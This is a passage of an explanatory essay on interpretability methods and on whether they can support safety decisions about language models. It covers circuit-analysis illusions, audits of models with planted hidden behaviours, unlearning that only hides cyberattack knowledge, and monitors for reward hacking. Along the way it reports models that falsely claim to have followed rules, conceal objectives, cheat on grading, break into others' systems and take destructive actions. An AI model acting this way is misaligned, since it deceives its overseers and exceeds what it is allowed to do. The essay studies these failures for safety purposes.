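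Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. In one task, the model reads that Mary and John went to a shop and that John gave some milk to somebody, and it correctly fills in "Mary". Earlier research had found that some attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. A feed-forward layer between these two groups of heads seemed to contribute almost nothing.

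The researchers trained a direction in that layer so that patching it would reverse the signal and make the model prefer "John". They did the same in the residual stream, which does carry the signal. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction and patched again:

| What they patched | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0% |
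| Trained direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that the wrong name was ahead on average. Patching the whole feed-forward layer slightly helped the right name, but patching one direction inside it removed nearly half of the right name's lead. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect, whereas the residual stream direction kept most of its effect after the same change. The layer has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activations are disconnected. A search for a direction that changes the answer can therefore use many disconnected dimensions to build a misleading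 one.

### What the reply disputes

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend the search method, which some of them had developed. They point out that the patch in the feed-forward layer changed only 4.2 per cent of answers, on a task that GPT-2 gets right about 92 per cent of the time. They would call this a failure to find anything. The right name's lead can also halve without changing the answer, as when its probability falls from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several components often share a signal, so three that each removed half of the lead would together reverse the answer.

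Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for misleading directions rejects good ones. In the toy network, they removed the disconnected part of the third unit's direction and found that the patch kept only 20 per cent of its effect, giving an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But this result depends on leaving the remaining part shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their code, gives an output of 5. The same procedure gives 5 for the misleading direction, so the test doesn't distinguish them in this network. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden units would make the misleading direction the genuine one. They think it is meaningful in real models, where such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

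The reply's best criticism is of a further experiment on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may do no more than insert one particular answer. Wu and colleagues say that researchers should train on many examples and test on others.

The two groups agree more than their titles suggest. Both found the signal about the names in the residual stream and very little of it in the feed-forward layer. They disagree about whether a pathway that normal inputs do not use counts as part of the explanation. Such a pathway cannot explain the model's ordinary answers, but "dormant" only means that the inputs in the experiment did not activate it. A safety engineer might want to know whether an unusual prompt could activate it.

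### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

Even when interventions work as they should, their results may fit several explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough for them to check a huge number of candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

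There are several ways to compute XOR. A network could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Or it could check for "A but not B" and for "B but not A", and accept either. The two methods always give the same answer, but they compute different intermediate values. When both inputs are true, "A or B" and "A and B" are both true in the first method, while "A but not B" and "B but not A" are both false in the second.

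The researchers first looked for circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. They found 85, and the neurons in each could be interpreted as logical steps in about 536 ways on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. The researchers then started from two algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' steps under patching. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to match their steps to neurons.

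The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the number of neurons in each hidden layer rose from two to five. No network had exactly one interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

The problem probably looks worse in these tasks because they are so simple. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a circuit needs to get only four cases right, apart from some added noise. Networks that learned several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. A language model has to handle far more varied inputs, which could rule out many candidate explanations, but it also has far more components that could form them. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to large models, but say that anyone who expects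 the problem to disappear needs to show why.

The paper also considers whether it matters that several explanations can fit the same behaviour. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Similarly, if someone only wants to predict or control a model, several explanations may be equally good. This argument holds as long as the explanations agree on every case of interest. Two circuits that give the same predictions when the model runs normally can give different ones when a neuron is switched off, and an engineer who wants to prevent a failure has to know which is right.

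Requiring evidence about the parts of the model that an explanation leaves out is more useful than choosing the smallest circuit, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different account. The completeness test that Arora and colleagues used for subject-verb agreement provides this evidence. If another circuit could have taken over, the model would still have preferred the right verb, but it did not.

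### Readable features in a random network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied sparse autoencoders to models that had learned nothing. They used the Pythia family of open models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared several versions of each:

- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
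- the trained model with its parameters replaced by random numbers of similar size, in one version including the rows of numbers for the tokens and in another keeping them
- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random row every time a token occurred.

For 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder, a language model described what activated the feature, then used the description to predict which tokens in other examples would activate it. In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random models as for the trained one. For the control, they were little better than guessing.

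The control suggests that descriptions can predict features in a random model because each word still starts with the same row of numbers every time. The layers scramble the row for "Texas" in a similar way each time, so an autoencoder can learn a feature that is active on that word. The description "the word Texas" then predicts the feature very well, even though the model has learned nothing about Texas. Giving the word a new row each time, as the control does, removes the pattern. Heap and colleagues also found some evidence, in toy networks, that random layers can make their inputs look more like a sum of a few features.

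Features from trained models may still be meaningful despite this result. When the researchers measured how many different tokens activated each feature, they found that features in the later layers of trained models were active on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Earlier studies of one-layer language models and of models trained on chess games had also found clear differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score for descriptions is not enough, and that researchers should routinely run the same test on a random model.

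Interventions can provide the missing evidence. A random network may have a feature that is active on "Texas", but replacing it with one for "California" will not make the network name the capital of California. The Dallas experiment is therefore much better evidence of learned knowledge than a good label. The 95 per cent score that Tigges and colleagues reported for predicting when neurons fire needs a random baseline. Their test of repairing the model's predictions has less need of one, because a random model has no useful predictions to repair.

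### Simple baselines and steering

If a label describes what a feature does, amplifying the feature should make the model's output match the label more closely. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AxBench* for 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma 2 models. They compared autoencoder features with much simpler methods, including asking for the concept in the prompt.

A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the grades, which is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals, or zero if any grade is zero. In a later study, researchers asked a model how to say "good evening" in French while amplifying an "alcohol" feature. The model answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about drinking. The answer got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and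 1 for fluency, so its score was 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5.

The researchers also tested how well each method detected a concept in a text, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between two averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
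| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

The linear probe worked by hand earlier, which takes the difference between two averages, beat the autoencoders on both tasks. Wu and colleagues accept that poor automatic labels partly explain this. Choosing features with labelled examples instead raised the autoencoders' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, though counting words did about as well, and it did not improve steering. A feature that is active whenever a concept is present may not be a good way to make the model produce that concept.

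In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) argued that the comparison had been unfair to autoencoders. They matched features to the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches for each setting. These features steered Gemma 2 9B less well than prompting did, but on several forums they did about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*.

This shows that some features have the effects their labels describe, but it doesn't overturn the original result. *AxBench* set the concepts in advance, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts for which they had found a good feature. Prompting also scored higher on their simpler labels, and they did not manage to steer a Llama model well. They write that *AxBench* used one steering strength for all features, but the *AxBench* paper describes choosing the best strength for each concept. They also found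 grading mistakes. In one case, a feature for Spain made the model write a comment in Spanish, and the grader gave it no credit for the concept.

It also helps to choose features by their effects as well as by what activates them. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports a 23 per cent improvement over unfiltered features in one layer of Gemma 2 2B. But the unfiltered features scored only 0.14 out of 2, so a 23 per cent rise in that score would bring it to about 0.17.

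*AxBench* ranks methods by how well they control a model, which is different from how well they explain it. Prompting is the best way to make a model talk about baseball, but it reveals nothing about how the model represents baseball. The low scores for autoencoders are a reason to doubt that a feature's label describes what the feature does, but a much weaker reason to doubt a circuit whose steps researchers have tested one by one.

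### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

An explanation is most useful if it predicts what a model will do in untested situations. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They predicted whether a model's answers would be correct on tasks that included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions.

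Researchers first identified internal variables that the model used to solve a task. With one method, they then intervened on the model to check whether it was using those variables on a new input. With the other, they used the variables' values to predict whether the model's answer would be right. Both methods worked well on familiar kinds of input. On unfamiliar kinds, they did better than predictors built from internal information that had no known causal role. This is good evidence that causal explanations have practical value, although the researchers had to know the task well enough to say which variables to look for.

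However, a correct prediction does not prove that an explanation is true. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers on an artificial task that the models could solve by more than one rule. The attention patterns on familiar inputs predicted which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar ones, even when ablation showed that the model's use of the rule did not depend on those patterns. Patterns that reliably predict the rule without being its mechanism may be enough for a warning system, but changing them would not fix the model.

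Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, set up a public competition to test how well people can predict the behaviour of stronger models. It uses olympiad mathematics problems and some of the best models from the AI Mathematical Olympiad. Entrants receive a problem that a model has solved and must predict whether the model will also solve altered versions. In one geometry problem, for example, the organisers can change a triangle's side lengths and calculate the new answer with a short program. If the model fails on most of the altered versions, its original success counts as fragile.

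The organisers tried two simple methods on sample data, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. A linear probe on the model's activations was right 58 per cent of the time (±7.5 points), and a method based on signs of uncertainty while the model wrote out its reasoning was right 69 per cent of the time (±10 points). The probe may therefore be barely better than guessing, and the second method doesn't explain how the model solves anything.

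The rules allow entrants to use any information about the model, including statistics from its outputs alone. A winning entry would therefore be evidence for interpretability only if it beat methods that ignore the model's internals. The hidden test is also small, with 30 problems and at least eight models, or about 240 cases. Even if the cases were independent, the margin of error would be about 6 points either way, and cases that share a problem are not independent. The organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026 and a workshop for 11 or 12 December.

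### Does written reasoning explain the answer?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is the cheapest explanation available and the easiest to read, and it may be true or false like any other. Researchers can test it by planting a hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question. Suppose it answers B.
2. Ask again, but add a hint that points to C, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
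3. If the model now answers C, the hint probably caused the change.
4. Check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

If the reasoning supports C with facts from the question and never mentions the professor, it has left out the cause of the answer. The researchers must also allow for chance, because a model may give different answers to the same question. If it switches from B to C in 20 per cent of cases with the hint and 5 per cent without it, about a quarter of the switches made with the hint had nothing to do with it.

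Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Both models are now old, so we can't assume these figures hold for current ones.

The experiment is also a hard test because a model can follow a simple hint without working anything out, so it has no need to write about it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported later in 2025 that models nearly always revealed their use of a hint when it was too complicated to use without written steps. The experiment by Gurnee and colleagues on school mathematics supports this, because writing out the steps partly made up for the loss of Claude's silent reasoning. The models therefore relied partly on the written steps, which makes those steps better evidence than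 an account the model gives afterwards.

More recent measurements compare a model's written reasoning with its activations. In the 2026 results on test awareness in Claude, descriptions of the activations, which contain errors, sometimes mentioned a test when the written reasoning did not. Removing similar representations made the model behave worse, so a monitor who reads only the text could miss something that affects behaviour.

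Written reasoning can thus be accurate about the steps a model needs to write down while omitting other influences on its answer. An engineer can check each step of a long calculation, but the text is much weaker evidence that nothing else, such as a tendency to please the user, affected the answer.

### Choosing the prompts that matter

A vague or wrong explanation can do well on random prompts. Suppose two explanations of a model make the same prediction for 95 per cent of prompts. A test on 1,000 random prompts would include only about 50 where their predictions differ, and even the wrong explanation could score 95 per cent. It is better to find prompts where the predictions differ and write down both predictions before running the model.

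People given the explanations should also predict the model's behaviour better than people who have seen only its earlier answers. Otherwise, the explanations may add nothing to what people can learn from those answers. Another group could receive equally detailed explanations that the same method produced from a randomised copy of the model. If this group predicted just as well, the benefit would come from the detail or confident wording of the explanations rather than from anything the method had found.

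Gao and colleagues met part of this standard when they used the bracket circuit in their sparse model to predict that the model would fail on long lists. Someone who had seen only its correct answers on ordinary lists would have expected it to handle longer ones too. A comparable result for a large model would be to correctly predict, from its internals, a failure that its testers did not expect.

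## Can present methods support a decision that a model is safe?

Before releasing a language model, a company may want its researchers to explain a known failure, find undiscovered ones, or show that no serious failure remains. These tasks require very different amounts of understanding.

Researchers explaining a known failure have the prompt and the output, and they can rerun the model as often as they like. They need to understand only the part of the computation that produced that output. Researchers looking for unknown failures don't know where to search, but a tool that often misses failures is still useful because they can confirm the ones it finds by reproducing the behaviour. Ruling failures out is harder because there is no behaviour to reproduce, and a failure could be in any part of the model that researchers don't understand. They therefore need to understand nearly all of it.

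Suppose a model has ten hidden faults and a method has a 75 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The method will almost certainly find at least one. The chance that it finds all ten is 0.75^10, or about 6 per cent.

### A wrong tool and a silent correction

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its automated tests showed that the model sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one case, a user asked the model to solve a sum by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. It might have planned to mislead the user, or it might have relied on its own arithmetic.

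Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of the model's activations, which suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model answered, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the conflict but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the first part of this account. Features for "ends in 91" were active on the original sum, and the final answer depended more on them than on the tool's result. A few features out of millions were enough to explain the failure.

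A model's motives are harder to confirm than its actions. During the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, researchers examined a training run in which it was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its script claiming that it had not. Anyone who reads the script can see the contradiction. Descriptions of the model's activations presented the line as a trick to mislead a grader, but the method that produces these descriptions is known to invent details.

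Such investigations have become more urgent. Lindsey writes that Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up unauthorised actions. Anthropic's interpretability team now puts much of its effort into finding out why they did so.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Researchers can test how well people find unknown failures by planting one in a model. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in its grading and hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to discover what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. According to Amodei, some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively.

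The exercise showed that people can find a concealed objective, but four teams and one model are too few to measure how much the internal tools added. The same people also can't repeat the search with different tools, because they now know the answer. Later experiments have therefore used AI agents as auditors, but agents with natural language autoencoders usually missed this same model's hidden motive when they could not see its training data.

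### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

AuditBench is a larger test of this kind. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. The agent succeeded if any of the guesses was right. It made 16 attempts per model with each set of tools:

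| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper model that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. Steering requires that access, and it made the agent perform worse. Models steered towards honesty often claimed to have faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

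Other internal tools helped with some models. One target expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. However, it succeeded in 15 attempts when a helper wrote the first words of the target's answers.

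Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from documents describing it were the easiest to audit. The hardest had learned it from example conversations and had then received the stronger of two kinds of training not to confess to it. Audits of these models succeeded 22.2 per cent of the time on average, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who tested an auditing method only on the easier models would greatly overestimate how well it works on the harder ones.

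Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an agent can receive the right evidence and still miss the behaviour. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about code. Better auditors may close some of this gap even if the tools don't improve.

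Internal tools also take time that an auditor could spend on something else. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that handle clinical cases and gave an agent 15 turns to audit them. Each request for an internal reading used two of those turns.

### What neurons added to an audit

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap reported a more favourable result. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Fine-tuning seemed to reuse neurons that already had a suitable function, so the neurons that had changed gave clues about what the model had learned.

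新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the figures. The researchers collected 68 fine-tuned models, of which 58 had a hidden behaviour and 10 were clean. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 three times with each set of tools, without knowing what the model had learned:

| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
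| Outputs, and steering along the direction that fine-tuning had changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, and readings from neurons | 75% |

Neuron readings therefore added 14 points to what a simpler internal method had achieved. Internal methods are useful for finding behaviour that the outputs don't show. One model, for example, had learned to bring up Israeli food only in the year 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times.

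These figures are not comparable with AuditBench's, because the auditor, the models and the scoring were different. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the audits, and it may have made some of the same mistakes as the auditor. A bigger limitation is that the auditor could compare each model with a version from before the fine-tuning. A new frontier model has gone through months of training that changed almost everything in it, and no earlier version is known to be free of the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own models: narrow fine-tuning leaves a small, readable trace, but a fault acquired gradually might not leave one.

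### How much a clean audit should reassure anyone

Suppose that 1,000 models go to an auditor, that 200 of them have a hidden behaviour, and that the auditor never raises a false alarm. An auditor who finds 75 per cent of the behaviours will pass 50 faulty models along with the 800 clean ones. Of the models that pass, 50 in 850, or about 6 per cent, are faulty. The same calculation for other success rates gives:

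| Share of hidden behaviours found | Faulty models among those that pass |
|---|---|
| No audit | 20% |
| 40% | 13% |
| 61% | 9% |
| 75% | 6% |
| 99% | 0.2% |

If a model has a 20 per cent chance of having a dangerous fault, and an audit that finds three-quarters of such faults finds nothing, the chance falls to about 6 per cent. That is still far too high for a fault that could kill people. The 20 per cent is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. The calculation also assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones.

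Real auditors also raise false alarms. If an auditor wrongly flagged none of ten clean models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A company that got a false alarm on one clean model in four would soon start to ignore the alarms.

Combining methods can help. If output tests miss half of all faults and an internal audit misses a quarter, together they miss one in eight, provided that they fail independently. They may not, just as two relief valves exposed to the same dirt may fail together. The Israeli food example is encouraging because the internal method worked where the outputs showed nothing. Repeating the same audit would add much less, since it would probably miss the same faults each time.

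### Forgotten or only hidden?

If a developer finds that a model contains knowledge of how to attack computer systems, they may try to remove it through further training, called unlearning. They usually check the result with a multiple-choice test. If the score falls to 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing among four answers, the knowledge seems to be gone.

Shone and Dunlap tested public models that had gone through this training on 1,987 questions about cybersecurity. They asked the models to pick A, B, C or D, and they also removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. For example, a model that picks letters at random might still give the right answer a probability of 0.004 and the others 0.001 each. It would fail the usual test of picking a letter, even though it ranks the right answer first.

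新智元 reports that 14 of the 23 models did this on most of the questions they had answered correctly before the training. The study found two main ways in which the training had hidden the answers:

- In some models, text about cybersecurity worked like a trigger that disrupted the computation. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test were of this kind.
- In others, the model seemed to reach the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the output. Neurons that are active on all text had become 3 to 50 times stronger, and with one method hundreds of times stronger.

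Changing the models' internals confirmed that the answers were still there. In several cases, restoring a few dozen of one model's about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state put some of the suppressed answers back in first place. With two other methods, the researchers removed a single direction from the activations, and the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first rose from 32 to 47 per cent before the change to 72 to 84 per cent after it.

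Outside tests can also raise the suspicion that training has hidden knowledge rather than removed it. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten. The models then recovered other facts that could not be inferred from the first set, and their accuracy returned to 88 per cent of its original level. In Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), models that passed the standard tests did less well when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. Internal methods also explained how the training had hidden the knowledge, which a developer could use to design a better method.

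Hiding an answer is still worthwhile if the company keeps the model on its own servers, because most users will not get past the block. It is much less useful for a model with public weights, since anyone with the skill can restore the neurons. The nine models that did not fail the second test may still be unsafe, because another method might recover what this one missed.

### Monitoring a model in use

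A company that can't rule out a failure before release can try to catch it as it happens. A monitor only has to detect signs of failure, so building one requires much less understanding of the model than proving the model safe.

Shone and Dunlap tried using single neurons to detect harmful text. They chose neurons by reading what activated them and what they added to the output, so they needed no labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer who has such examples will usually do better to train a classifier. Neurons are more useful for a new kind of harm for which nobody has collected examples yet. Nanda's team was similarly disappointed by classifiers built from sparse autoencoder features, which is one reason *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends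 trying simple methods first.

In September 2026, Goodfire reported in *Models know when they're reward hacking* that an internal signal accompanies reward hacking, getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Its researchers built probes that detect this signal fast enough to use while a model is running. They cite an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how to get away with cheating on a test. A probe for cheating could warn of such behaviour, but it might not detect a model doing harm for some other reason.

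The alternative is to read what the model writes, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Internal monitors may soon be needed to detect problems that do not appear in the text.

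### What system cards do with internal evidence

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and tests. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicate that the model is "aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them. To correct this behaviour, teaching the model that an action is forbidden won't help much if it already represents the action that way.

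Anthropic based its main safety claim on an automated assessment of the model's behaviour. Its launch announcement said that the level of misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. Evidence from the model's internals helped to interpret bad behaviour that the tests had already found, but it did not show that the tests had found all of it.

According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic set aside 24 hours for tests before its own staff could use the model as an agent. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about 12 assessments in parallel and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. But the tests missed the model's most concerning behaviours, which were found only later. Researchers using internal methods then often found representations of rule-breaking and concealment during such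 actions, even when the model's written reasoning gave no sign of them. These methods were more useful once researchers knew which actions to examine.

### Amodei's goal for 2027

In 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also hoped for something like a medical scan for AI, with a high probability of revealing problems such as tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks. He said he would "bet strongly" on having it within five to ten years.

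By December 2026, an auditor with internal tools had identified 75 per cent of one set of planted behaviours. However, these were small changes to existing models, and results on AuditBench's hardest models were far worse. Nobody knows how many problems a real model has, so nobody can say whether a method has found most of them. The 24-hour test of Mythos Preview is the closest to a realistic trial, and it missed the most important problems.

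Present methods are not close to reliably detecting most problems in a frontier model. That goal could still be met during 2027, especially if AI agents do more of the auditing. But Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are even suitable for the crucial failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

### What a certifier could sign

Someone who certifies pressure vessels has a list of questions that must have answers before a vessel goes into service. For a language model, only some of them do:

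| Certifier's question | Answer for a language model |
|---|---|
| What caused this failure? | Often a partial explanation, which researchers can test by changing the model's internals |
| Did the repair remove the cause? | Sometimes. Internal checks can show that it did not |
| How often will the product fail in normal use? | A bound from tests, if the use is narrow and stable |
| How can each part fail, and how often? | Unknown |
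| Does the product do anything that nobody asked for? | Audits can find some such behaviours but cannot rule out others |

A certifier could approve the hospital model that sorts referral letters if staff can correct a misdirected letter, because the third answer is then enough for that job. Other narrow uses need more. Amodei points out that lenders must legally be able to explain mortgage decisions, which keeps such models out of that work. An attribution graph would be a poor substitute for that explanation, since the method fails on most prompts.

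For a general chatbot or agent, the certifier could not sign a statement that the model is safe. The evidence supports, at most, a statement that certain auditors, using certain tools for a certain time, found no serious problem. For that statement to be informative, the developer would have to report how often those auditors miss problems. It could measure this rate by planting known faults in copies of the model it wants to release, mixing them with unaltered copies, and having the auditors search without knowing which is which. Inspectors of metal parts test their equipment similarly, on samples with cracks of known size.
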